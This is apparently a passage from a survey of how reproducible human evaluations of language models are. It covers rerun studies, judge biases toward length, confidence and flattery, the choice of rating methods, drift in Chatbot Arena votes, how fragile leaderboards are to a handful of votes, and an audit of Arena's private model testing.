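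Gu and colleagues asked judges to rank two summaries of the same document (1 was the better rank). Their own system averaged 1.38 and its rival 1.57. One rerun, in Dublin, kept that order (1.27 and 1.33), and the other, in Bielefeld, reversed it (1.49 and 1.46). But the Bielefeld result is close to a tie, because a difference of 0.03 over 63 to 67 items amounts to about two items.

The Dublin scores differ about as much from the original scores as from Bielefeld's, even though Dublin and the original study agreed on the winner. Ties explain this. If the judges ranked every pair of summaries either 1 and 2 or tied at 1, the averages imply that the Dublin judges declared a tie about 40% of the time, compared with about 5% in the other two studies.

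For these three experiments, the organisers also had language models do the judges' task, using as many models per item as there had been judges. On the definitions, the models reproduced the original order, with error rates of 25%, 35% and 85%. On the summaries, they agreed with both the original and Dublin results. On the rewritten sentences, their rankings didn't clearly support either the original or the rerun, matching the original on 10 of the 15 ranks and the rerun on 9.

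Belz and colleagues treat strong agreement of this kind as a sign that the result that disagrees is further from the truth, though they stress that even a careful rerun may have drawn an unusual group of judges. The argument is most persuasive for the definitions, because a definition either contains an error or does not. For overall quality, the agreement shows only that the models share a preference with one group of people.

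### Ties, scales and the number of judges

A tie option can affect whether a result replicates, as an experiment from the 2024 round shows. Liu and colleagues had asked judges which of two continuations of a text was more fluent, and let them call the two equal. They compared their own system with four others. If the most common answer in each comparison counts as its result, both reruns confirmed two of the four results. In the two that failed, the most common original answer had been a tie. Against GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, ties fell from 40% of judgements to 23% in one rerun and 32% in the other. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, who ran one of the repeats, report in *ReproHum #0927-03* that their participants were more inclined than the original judges to choose one continuation over the other.

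Removing the ties does not restore full agreement. In the other failed match-up, the rival system won 57% of decisive judgements in the original, then 49% and 58% in the reruns. The results of a preference evaluation that allows ties therefore depend partly on how readily its raters choose a tie.

Ratings on a scale can be even less stable. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues on meeting summaries, human-written summaries scored 4.70 out of 5 in the original, 2.40 in one rerun and 4.60 in the other. The rerun with the 2.40 score kept 12 of 21 pairwise ranks, little better than chance, and the other kept 18. In another 2024 experiment, both laboratories recalculated the original averages from the raw responses before any new judging. Neither obtained the published figures, and their results also differed from each other.

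The 2025 overview pools 26 assessments from three years of reruns. The team rated reproducibility as good for 8, medium for 13 and poor for 5, but the underlying figures are only roughly comparable because some rest on two studies and others on three. Results tended to vary less between studies when there were more judges. Of the 14 assessments with at least seven judges, 13 had a CV* below 23. The two least reproducible assessments both involved counting, such as finding every repetition in a text.

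The results give little reason to think that comparisons between systems are inherently more repeatable than ratings of single outputs. Comparisons had a lower average CV* (16.35, against 23.06 for ratings), but a few very poor results pull up the average for ratings. The median was slightly higher for comparisons (20.48) than for ratings (18.16). Formats that force a winner and a loser also lower CV*, as in the experiment by Bai and colleagues.

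### How far the results carry over to chat models

Across the eight reruns of 2025, 29 of 41 pairwise rankings stayed the same under the stricter count of errors in definitions. If the experiment on rewritten sentences is excluded, 23 of 26 did. New judges usually found the same large differences between systems, and most of the reversals outside the two worst cases involved systems that had originally scored almost the same. The drift in raw scores matters less for Arena, because its scores only compare models with one another.

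A successful rerun of these experiments is weak evidence that a comparison of today's leading chat models would replicate, because those models are much closer in quality. The experiments date from 2018 to 2022. The most capable models in the 2025 round were from GPT-3's generation, and some of the others produced visibly broken text. In the Heidelberg rerun of the question experiment, the best system beat the worst 84% of the time, whereas the 26-point gap between Arena's first and tenth models corresponds to a win rate of about 54%.

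The failures do not apply directly to Arena either. Many of these studies had between two and seven judges, and some of the reversals may be due more to too few judgements than to unstable tastes. Arena reduces that problem by collecting thousands of votes per model, but this doesn't address changes in who votes or how they use the tie button.

Judges in the original and repeat evaluations generally assessed the same outputs. In that respect, the results were easier to reproduce than a live ranking such as Arena, where the prompts change as well as the people. Steen and Markert say a new sample of questions would probably produce more variation. ReproNLP is unlikely to test the effect of changing the questions, since its organisers expect the 2025 edition to be the last.

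### Recording how an evaluation was done

The project's main practical recommendation is to keep better records. Its partners fill in the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a form that Shimorina and Belz published in 2022. It records details such as how many judges took part, what answers they could give, which quality they assessed, and whether they compared outputs or scored each one alone. A team repeating the evaluation can then at least see which conditions it has changed.

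Belz and colleagues found that authors may believe they have answered every question on a form even when their descriptions are too general to follow. One remedy is to have an outsider fill in the form and see where they get stuck, though this takes more work.

A datasheet would not reveal a shuffling bug either. For such errors, *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024) recommends trial runs, better testing of code, pre-registration (publishing the plan before collecting data) and corrections after publication. Corrections are rare. When Reiter asked the journal in the original search, it reported having published one correction to experimental results between 2013 and 2022.

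Official checklists may not close the gap soon. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers from four decades and identified 22 recurring concerns about evaluation, including flawed human studies. Many of the 22 do not appear explicitly in institutional checklists. Even the question experiment, one of the most repeatable on record, could be rerun only after ReproHum asked the authors for the original judging interface and the exact batches of questions, which were not public.

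## Controlled experiments on judges: what moves a preference

A rerun of a human evaluation may change the judges, the instructions and the recruiting site at once. A controlled experiment holds most of these steady and varies one feature of the answers or the procedure. Such experiments help explain how two careful teams can rank the same models differently.

### What an overall rating leaves out

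In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) examined which faults a single overall rating reflects. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models of the time and the rest by people. One group of paid judges rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. A separate group checked each text for ten kinds of error.

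The team then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it by 0.95 points and a formatting error by 0.76. A factual error lowered it by only 0.35, about a third as much as a refusal. Misrepresenting material in the request, as when a summary changes what the article said, lowered it by 0.21.

Differences in how well judges spot each fault may explain part of this gap. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.94 for refusals but 0.64 for factual errors. If some of the factual-error marks were mistaken, the estimated penalty for a factual error would be too low.

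Judges' general impressions of an answer also affected their marks on specific qualities. As a check, the team sometimes showed judges an answer to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less true, yet judges marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Elangovan and colleagues warn that well-written text benefits from it, because people tend to believe statements that are easy to read. They sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 used opinion scales to grade whether a model's answers were correct and complete. They recommend splitting an answer into single facts and checking each one.

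### Confident answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. Paid judges again marked the errors, and the three authors carefully checked a subset.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors according to paid judges | Factual errors according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
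| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The paid judges found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the authors found the most. The authors checked 300 answers for each kind of error, spread over five versions of the instructions, so each of their percentages rests on roughly 60 answers and the order of the five versions could be partly chance. The 22-point gap for assertive answers is much too large to be chance. But the authors expected confidence to mislead people, so they were not neutral judges.

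Lack of time probably explains some of the missed errors. Judges earned 60p for checking two texts, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical judge spent less than three minutes on the pair, even though the instructions were to look up doubtful facts on Google or Wikipedia.

Overall ratings also varied with tone. Assertive answers averaged 3.84, answers without a special instruction 3.75 and cautious ones 2.95, so hedging lowered ratings far more than extra confidence raised them. But the cautious instruction was extreme, telling the model to write as if it did not know the topic. A brief warning about one doubtful fact might lower ratings much less.

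### Length, lists and flattery

Those models date from 2023. In more recent vote records, style is still associated with winning, but it is hard to tell which feature is responsible. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 decisive votes from a French arena and finds that many of the associations with formatting, length and language overlap. If long answers also tend to have more headings and more content, their length, headings or content could explain why they win.

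Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They used 100 pairs for each feature, and a majority of three human judges decided each pair.

People chose the flattering version about half the time, while model judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. With only 100 pairs, the human figure could be off by about ten points either way. Lists did better than flattery. Reward models, which score answers during training, strongly favoured lists and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. In an existing set of human choices, people picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none.

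In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), however, participants rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality on average, both in a study of hypothetical situations and in one with live conversations. A difference in design might explain the conflict. Bharadwaj and colleagues' judges saw the flattering and plain versions together, in reply to opinions that a model had made up. People may recognize flattery more easily when it is meant for somebody else and the plain version is next to it, though neither experiment tested this.

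*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that preferred answers were slightly more validating on average in three collections of human preferences, including votes from Chatbot Arena. However, the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so some of the apparent preference for flattery may be a preference for correct answers.

Length has a clearer effect. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until the text began to repeat itself. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks, and 51 practising lawyers compared the answers in pairs. The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time, but that answer was also usually longer.

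The team then regenerated the weaker answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and returning lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. If being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of its advantage is associated with length. Removing that share across all the comparisons would cut the win rate from 66.9% to about 56%. A test with 90% power would then need about 800 judgements instead of 92.

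Yang and colleagues do not call this a bias, because thorough legal work covers more exceptions and so tends to run longer. But the median comparison took the lawyers less than two minutes, and they may have used length as a shortcut.

### Comparing, rating and ticking boxes

The same lawyers also marked answers against checklists written by legal experts, using one method or the other for each task. With checklists, the answer from the higher level came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Lawyers gave both answers the same mark on a criterion in about three-quarters of cases.

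This difference grew when the team pooled the judgements on each task. The rankings from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for those from checklists. A team using comparisons could reasonably report clear differences in quality where a team using checklists could report almost none. These results do not show that comparisons measure legal quality better, because the intended order came from the instructions given to the model, and comparisons may have matched it more closely partly because they are more affected by length.

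In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared six methods at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Four produced scores, and the other two were interviews and written comments. Twenty people took part, five for each scoring method. Four models each supplied a strong and a weak answer to one question about an office web page, and every participant judged the same eight texts.

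| Method | Order of the models, best first | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing texts in pairs | GPT-4, Luminous, Llama 2, Mistral | 61 minutes |
| Picking the best and worst of four | GPT-4, Mistral, Llama 2, Luminous | 38 minutes |
| Answering yes or no to each criterion | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral | 33 minutes |
| Rating each criterion from 1 to 5 | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral | 26 minutes |

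GPT-4 ranked first under every method, but the order of the other three models changed. (The paper's text ranks Mistral last in the best-and-worst task, but its scores place Mistral second, which also matches the zero correlation it reports with the pairwise ranking.) Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since each method had different judges and some gaps were tiny, such as Llama 2's 53 against Luminous's 51 on the yes-or-no questions. Popp and colleagues say that five people per method are too few to compare the models.

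In the debriefing interviews, 45% of participants said they had difficulty deciding whether a text was "honest", one of the criteria. Many were at first unsure whether to judge how faithfully a text reproduced the web page or how well it answered the question. Two people can therefore give different scores because they are judging different things, a problem that was not visible in the scores alone.

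Comparing pairs was the slowest method here, although it took the lawyers less than half as long as the checklists. The number of texts explains most of this difference, since three texts make three pairs but eight make 28. At Fraunhofer, each comparison was quicker than a 1-to-5 rating of a text, taking about 2.2 minutes rather than 3.3. The team estimated that a properly sized study of the four models would cost €3,673 with comparisons and €169 with ratings. Both estimates depend on effect sizes from groups of five, and skipping the uninformative pairs would narrow the gap.

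### The judge's screen

The layout of the page might matter even when the method is the same. Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues studied this at Fraunhofer in a preregistered experiment (*Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*). On the original pages, many judges could not find the definitions of the criteria, which appeared only when they held the cursor over a small icon. Judges using the 1-to-5 ratings also had to keep scrolling back to the text.

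The team redesigned the rating page by adding an introduction, making the definitions open with a click, keeping the texts in view and replacing the separate labels for each criterion with one scale of agreement. Five new people then rated the same eight texts. They chose the middle rating 33 times out of 400, down from 59. Agreement between judges rose from 0.965 to 0.975, where 1 is perfect. It was already high because some of the texts were nonsense that anyone would mark down (one consisted of the letters A to E), so it had little room to rise.

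The new judges took 16 minutes longer on average, partly because they wrote more comments. Mertsiotaki and colleagues suggest that the extra time reflects more careful thought. That could explain the drop in middle ratings, but so could the new scale labels or the change of judges. The experiment measured consistency and ease of use, so it does not show whether a better page would change the ranking of the models.

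### Twenty-five opinions on one pair

Two teams that use the same method and the same page can still disagree, even if every judge is careful. Suppose 60% of potential judges prefer answer A to answer B. A panel of three will still choose B about 35% of the time, and two such panels will contradict each other 46% of the time. With 25 judges on each panel, the rate of contradiction falls to 26%.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used 50 open-ended prompts with ten pairs of answers to each. They collected 25 judgments of each pair, for a total of 12,500 preferences. They also collected 25 ratings for each of 750 individual answers.

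One of their measures of disagreement is

disagreement = 1 − (larger camp + half the ties) / all judges

If 11 people prefer the first answer, 9 prefer the second and 5 call them similar, splitting the 5 equally gives the first answer 13.5 of 25 votes. Disagreement is then 1 − 13.5/25, or 0.46, out of a maximum of 0.5. Another measure, entropy, is zero when everyone gives the same response and highest when responses are evenly spread. Most pairs had entropy towards the high end. For some pairs, people divided almost evenly among all the available responses, including strong preferences in both directions.

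Open-ended prompts are common. Jiang and colleagues used a model to classify about 35,000 short English requests from real users, and it labelled three-quarters of them open-ended.

Carelessness alone is unlikely to have produced these splits. Random clicking would reduce agreement on every pair to a similar degree, but agreement varied widely from pair to pair. Even splits may still come from judges wavering over a close choice as well as from differences in taste. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would have to show the same judges the same pair again later. Someone who really prefers the plainer of two metaphors should choose it both times.

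### Which disagreement to reduce

Some researchers would keep every judgement on a subjective question, because each reflects the judge's own beliefs and experience and none is more correct than another. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, agree that such disagreement is information, but object that all human data also contain mistakes. They would treat disagreement differently depending on the task. For example, if two people count the words in a document and get different totals, at least one is wrong. But people who disagree about whether a remark is sexist may both be right from their own point of view, and the evaluator should record the disagreement.

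To reduce the mistakes, they recommend short tasks, practice rounds and small pilots in which the evaluator investigates each disagreement. Elangovan and colleagues call for similar care in their ConSiDERS framework, which has six parts: consistency, scoring criteria, test sets that can distinguish between models, user experience, responsible AI and scalability. For consistency, they suggest that experts apply the guidelines independently and that the evaluator revise them if the experts disagree.

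Pursuing agreement between judges can go too far. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers who refined their definition of television violence until judges agreed closely, but the resulting definition put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have grouped the two programmes together.

High agreement can also hide a shared mistake. Hosking and colleagues' paid judges agreed fairly well about factual errors but missed most of the errors that the researchers found. Adding more judges of the same kind would have made the estimate of how common errors were more precise without correcting it.

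A vote between two chatbot answers mixes judgements of taste and accuracy. Someone may choose a wedding letter for its warmth without noticing that it gives the wrong date. Evaluators can learn more by asking about preference and accuracy separately, preferably with different people. When Hosking and colleagues asked the same people to rate answers overall and check them for errors, the checking made the overall ratings follow those errors more closely.

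Even when disagreement is worth keeping, someone may have to make a single decision. Kraus and Kroll had to choose between two filters that stop a workplace chatbot from answering controversial questions. The filters agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but mostly because both let nearly everything through. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The team took 50 questions that only the stricter filter had blocked and asked 80 people whether each called for a subjective or value-based answer. About 16 people judged each question, and their agreement was 0.21. The team averaged the responses, found that most questions leaned towards yes, and chose the stricter filter. That filter also blocks a smaller group of questions that leaned clearly towards no.

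## Vote records: how stable a live ranking is

A rerun of the experiment on rewritten sentences produced lower scores than the original, and Onderková and colleagues suggested that people might have come to expect more of AI. A single rerun could not test that idea, but researchers can test it with Arena's records, because the site kept some models open to voting for months or even more than a year. Arena has also released many individual votes, so researchers can delete or change a few and see how far the ranking moves.

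### The same models, judged later

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used Arena's public log from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes between models whose versions did not change. These were either dated releases, such as gpt-4-0613, which their makers offer as fixed versions, or open-weight models, whose trained weights are published. This left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

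For a given pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. The rise is also visible without a statistical model. In all fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024, the share rose between the two periods, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The direction of the trend is more certain than its rate. For the same pairs, month-by-month estimates put the share 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, an average rise of about 1.2 points a month. The headline figure is higher partly because 92% of the votes date from 2024. Most pairs were also on the site for only a few months, so the trend comes from many short, overlapping records. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, the share rose 1.10 points a month.

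Voters' choices between the two answers changed much less. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for A or B, while the share of ties stayed level. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month), and the uncertainty range allows a total change of at most 1.9 points in either direction over the seven months. In 2023 that share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, then stayed 4 to 6 points below its starting level from December. There were few votes and few models at first, so it is hard to tell whether preferences shifted. A flat average could also hide pairs of models that moved in opposite directions.

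Harsher verdicts can still affect the scores, because Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model when they calculate their own ratings. If 64 votes in 100 are decisive and the stronger model wins two-thirds of them, it scores 60.7 out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of 75 rating points. If 14 of those 64 votes become "both are bad", roughly the rise during 2024, it scores 58.3 and its lead shrinks to 58 points. The order stays the same, but the models appear closer together even though the stronger one still wins two-thirds of decisive votes.

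Across the site as a whole, models improved but voters judged answers more harshly, so the share of battles in which voters rejected both answers rose only slightly, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023.

### Other explanations for the drift

If the models did not change, the share of "both are bad" votes may have risen because voters became harder to please. Other possible causes are harder questions, changes in how companies ran the models, and changes to the voting page that nudged people towards a different button. The table shows how fast the share rose under checks for each of these.

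| Possible cause | Check | Rise per month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Adjust for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty labels | 1.63 |
| Harder prompts | Keep only easy, single-question English prompts | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Keep only models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the voting page | Compare votes only between one change and the next | 1.03 |
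| A few very active voters | Drop the most active 1% | 1.65 |
| Different people voting | Compare each voter with themselves | 1.90 |

The rise remained in every check, though it was noticeably smaller in some. Differences in the prompts are the hardest explanation to rule out, because the log contains no text. Its labels can show that a prompt involves problem solving, but not how hard the problem is. The closest match to repeated questions is a set of prompts the log marks as very common. The rise on these was 1.61 points a month, but the set is small and the uncertainty range includes zero.

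The within-voter check matters because ratings can fall even if no individual voter becomes harsher, when enthusiasts vote first and sceptics arrive later. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who appeared over at least a month and found that they became harsher. Among voters who judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, harshness rose by 2.30 points a month, with a wide margin of error because only 11,642 votes qualified.

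Later newcomers were also harsher. On the same pair, the chance that a person's first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points for each month later they first appeared. This is consistent with people bringing higher standards from using AI elsewhere, but the log does not record what else they had used. Seeing a strong model in one battle did not make voters harsher in the next, so any change in standards seems to have built up slowly.

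The log identifies each voter only by a scrambled code based on a network address, which weakens these checks. An office or a household may share one address, and one person may use several. Some apparent changes within a voter could therefore be changes in who was using the connection, and some apparent newcomers may be regulars on a new connection. In the same month, votes from regulars (addresses with at least ten earlier votes) were 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad". If regulars made up a growing share of apparent newcomers, they could account for part of the newcomer trend.

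Even if the voters did change, their standards may have stayed the same. Someone who has learned to test a chatbot's code before voting will reject answers they would once have accepted, because they now notice the errors. Researchers cannot tell from the votes whether voters are checking answers more closely or expecting more of them.

### Correcting the drift with unchanged models

A site can remove most of the drift without knowing its cause. To correct the figures for one model, Chen and colleagues estimated how the "both are bad" share changed each month across all the unchanged pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted that change from the model's figures. For example, if the share rose by 5 points on the model's pairs and by 4 points on the others over the same months, they would attribute only 1 point to the model itself.

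The test covered 18 models with at least 10,000 votes each over at least four months. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, so anyone tracking each model separately would have concluded that nearly all had got worse. The correction cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

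The correction would work just as well if everyone's prompts had become harder, so its success does not prove that the judges changed. A site could rule out harder prompts by showing voters some of the same saved prompts and answers every month. The corrected figure also should not replace the raw one, because a measure of satisfaction ought to fall if people now need more from a chatbot that has stayed the same.

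### How few votes decide first place

A ranking can also be fragile on a single day. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a released dataset of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place.

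Testing every possible set of votes would take too long, since there are 1.65 billion ways to choose just two. The team used a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and find the leader's closest rival.
2. Estimate how much the gap between the two would change without each vote.
3. Delete the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Fit the model again and check whether the order has changed.

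The last step means that any reported swap is real, although the shortcut may miss a smaller set that would also work.

Both of the deleted votes were upsets, in which the runner-up had lost to a far weaker model. In one case, a student had asked for C++ projects to put on a CV. When the team had the newer model GPT-5.1 compare the answers, it picked the GPT-4 preview's answer in both cases. An upset can still be a valid vote, because under the Bradley–Terry model weaker models sometimes win. A site that deleted every surprising vote would make its top-ranked models look stronger than they are.

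Deleting votes at random affects the ranking much less. When the team randomly deleted 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. With 0.1% deleted, it stayed first in 97% of trials. Removing two selected votes was enough to change the leader mostly because the top two models were so close. With the runner-up taken out of the data, it took 38. Sports rankings can be just as sensitive. In a record of 109,892 professional basketball games, removing 17 changed the top team.

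Accounting for error bars makes a ranking only somewhat more stable. Arena has used a ranking in which models share a place if their error ranges overlap. Under that rule, it still took only 29 deleted votes, or 0.05% of the total, to change which models were in first place.

The ranking on MT-Bench, the curated benchmark, was much more stable. Changing its top model took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because it used expert judges and carefully chosen prompts. They may be right, but MT-Bench compared only six models, so the gap between the top two may simply have been larger.

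### Deleting, reversing and adding votes

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, compared three kinds of change to the same Arena votes and to several other datasets. For each kind, they chose the changes with the largest estimated effect, up to 5% of the votes. Vision Arena, for questions about images, and WebDev Arena, for building web pages, are related sites.

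| Dataset | Votes | Deletions needed | Reversals needed | Additions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 57,477 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 | More than the limit |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 | More than the limit |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | More than the limit |

Reversing a vote usually has about twice the effect of deleting it, because one model loses a win and the other gains one. On Arena, adding nine votes was enough to change which model ranked first, even when the model with the higher score won every added comparison. The choice of which models to compare can therefore affect the top of the ranking.

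These counts are not exact minimums. Huang and colleagues needed two deletions on Arena and 18 on WebDev Arena, while the later study by Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five and 179. Both teams checked their swaps by refitting the scores, so the lower count is the better guide to how fragile a ranking is.

A stricter test counts the changes needed to put the lower model clearly ahead, with no overlap between the error ranges. Two deletions swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Arena, but it took 19 to separate them clearly. Across the datasets, clear separation took about 13 times as many changes on average as a simple swap. Thirty random changes hardly affected the overall order, but removing one well-connected model and all its votes, as can happen when a site retires a model, changed the rank of 28 others.

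Current rankings use far more votes, but the top models' scores can be just as close. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led by 2 points. If its opponents were about as strong as it was, deleting about 160 of its wins, or 0.6% of its votes, would erase that lead.

### Careless votes

Careless votes can change a model's rank without any deliberate manipulation. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that a 10% share of careless or hostile votes could move a model by up to five places. To test the effect of careless votes, they replaced a tenth of the released Arena votes with random ones and tracked three models. Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st.

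Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%. If one vote in ten is random, a model that should win 70% of the time wins 68%. This narrows the gaps between models without favouring any of them, so the two models' opposite moves are probably chance in a crowded part of the table. The paper gives positions instead of scores, and five places there might amount to only a few points. People can also vote deliberately to promote a chosen model, which Arena tries to limit by blocking bots and screening for unusual voting patterns.

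Nobody knows how many of Arena's voters are careless, and careless votes are hard to spot. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students who cared about the subject, gave them unlimited time and let them ask questions. The students judged answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, and their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A site that removed voters for disagreeing with others would therefore remove careful people too.

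A voter's overall ranking of the models may be more informative than any single vote, because people who disagree about individual answers often agree about which models are better. But estimating that ranking requires many votes per person. The log that Chen and colleagues used averages fewer than four votes per network address, so the method could check only frequent voters.

### Similar models and Luce's axiom

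All these rankings depend on the Bradley–Terry assumption that one score per model is enough. This assumption is related to Luce's 1959 choice axiom, which holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. For pairwise comparisons, this means that A's results against B and B's against C determine how often A should beat C.

The formula can go wrong when two options are nearly the same. Suppose a company releases a new version of a model that writes wedding letters in the same style as the old one but with fewer mistakes. Against an unrelated model, the old version wins 50% of the time and the new one 60%, so the formula predicts that the new version will beat the old one 60% of the time. But many voters in those first two contests chose by style and cared little about the mistakes. When voters compare the two versions directly, the mistakes are almost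 the only difference, so the new version might win 75% of the time, and no set of scores could then reproduce all three results.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 2023–24 Arena log. Before looking at any votes, they sorted pairs of models by how closely related the two models were. They then left out ties and estimated how much larger the gap between related models' scores would have to be to match their head-to-head results. They repeated the test on a smaller set of votes from 2025.

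| Relationship | Multiplier, 2023–24 | Multiplier, 2025 | A predicted 60% becomes (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 | 63.5% |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 | 62.5% |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.17 | 61.2% |
| Unrelated (the baseline) | 1 | 1 | 60% |

For example, the scores implied that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model would beat the 8-billion-parameter one 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them. The 2025 results show an effect in the same direction, but there are too few of them to establish its size for each type of pair.

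The size of the effect also depends on how ties are counted. Votes between versions end in a tie 44% of the time, compared with 35% for unrelated models. If each tie counts as half a win, the multiplier for versions falls from 1.37 to 1.19. Voters comparing near-copies seem either to be undecided or to prefer one more clearly than the models' scores suggest.

The cause is less certain. Pairs whose answers had more similar wording or formatting also had more decisive votes, as we would expect from the wedding letter example. But related models also tend to be good and bad at the same prompts, which could produce a similar pattern once votes on many prompts are combined. Bakshi and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by having four language models choose among three answers. When they combined the choices from all prompts, adding a near-copy took choices mainly from the original.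 When they compared choices on the same prompt, the effect was much smaller on average and could have been zero.

This matters little for the ranking itself. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and correcting the scores moved no model by more than 8 points. It matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In the team's simulations, votes against other models left the estimated win rate about 2.5 percentage points off, however many there were. About 260 direct votes between the two versions reduced the typical error to 3 points, and by the usual formula about 400 would reduce it to 2.5. Beyond that number, direct votes are more accurate than any number of votes against other models.

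### Who votes and what they ask

Few other sources could support tests like these. At HUMAINE's rate of about £2.25 a session, paying people for the 1.26 million votes on unchanged models would have cost about £2.8 million. The votes are also blind, so a company's reputation could not easily have caused the drift.

Arena's voters, however, are self-selected. The most active 1% of network addresses supplied 22% of the votes on unchanged models, and 57% of the votes were on English prompts. A stable result on Arena therefore shows stability only among the people who use it and on the topics they raise. Chen and colleagues suggest asking a panel of the same people to rate a fixed set of answers at regular intervals to find out whether the wider public has also become harder to please.

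## An audit of the main leaderboard: who gets tested and on what terms

Visitors to Arena write prompts and vote for the better of two answers, without choosing which models they see. Developers choose which models to submit, and the company that runs the site chooses how often each model appears and when to retire it. Developers can also compare their own unfinished models there before a launch, so the unpaid voters are testing products as well as ranking them. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and twelve co-authors, examines how these arrangements affect the scores.

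The authors had a stake in the result. Eight of the thirteen worked for Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, and Cohere had several models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that they began the study because one of those models, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in fewer battles than commercial rivals did. Their interpretations therefore deserve close scrutiny, though many of their counts come from records that Arena published.

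### Counting the hidden models

The team combined about 2 million battles with Arena's published rankings from January 2024 to April 2025, which covered 243 models from 42 providers. The published records leave out private tests, so the team looked for them with a script that visited the site about 150 times a day between January and March 2025 and asked the two models in each battle who they were. Arena discards votes in conversations where a model reveals its identity, so the script's 5,864 battles should not have affected the scores.

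The script found 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. The team found none from academic laboratories. Asking a model for its name is an imperfect way to identify its developer. Several of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and the team could not attribute 14 private models to a developer.

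Meta's 27 variants appeared shortly before it released its Llama 4 family of models in April 2025. The audit team could see that the variants existed but not how they scored, so nobody outside Meta and Arena can tell from the audit whether Meta published the best of the 27 scores. Some of the variants may also have been candidates for different products.

LMArena denied, in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, that it favoured large developers. It said that anyone could submit as many public and private variants as the site had room for, and that large laboratories submit more because they develop more. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. According to the audit, Cohere had submitted no private variants before it began these experiments.

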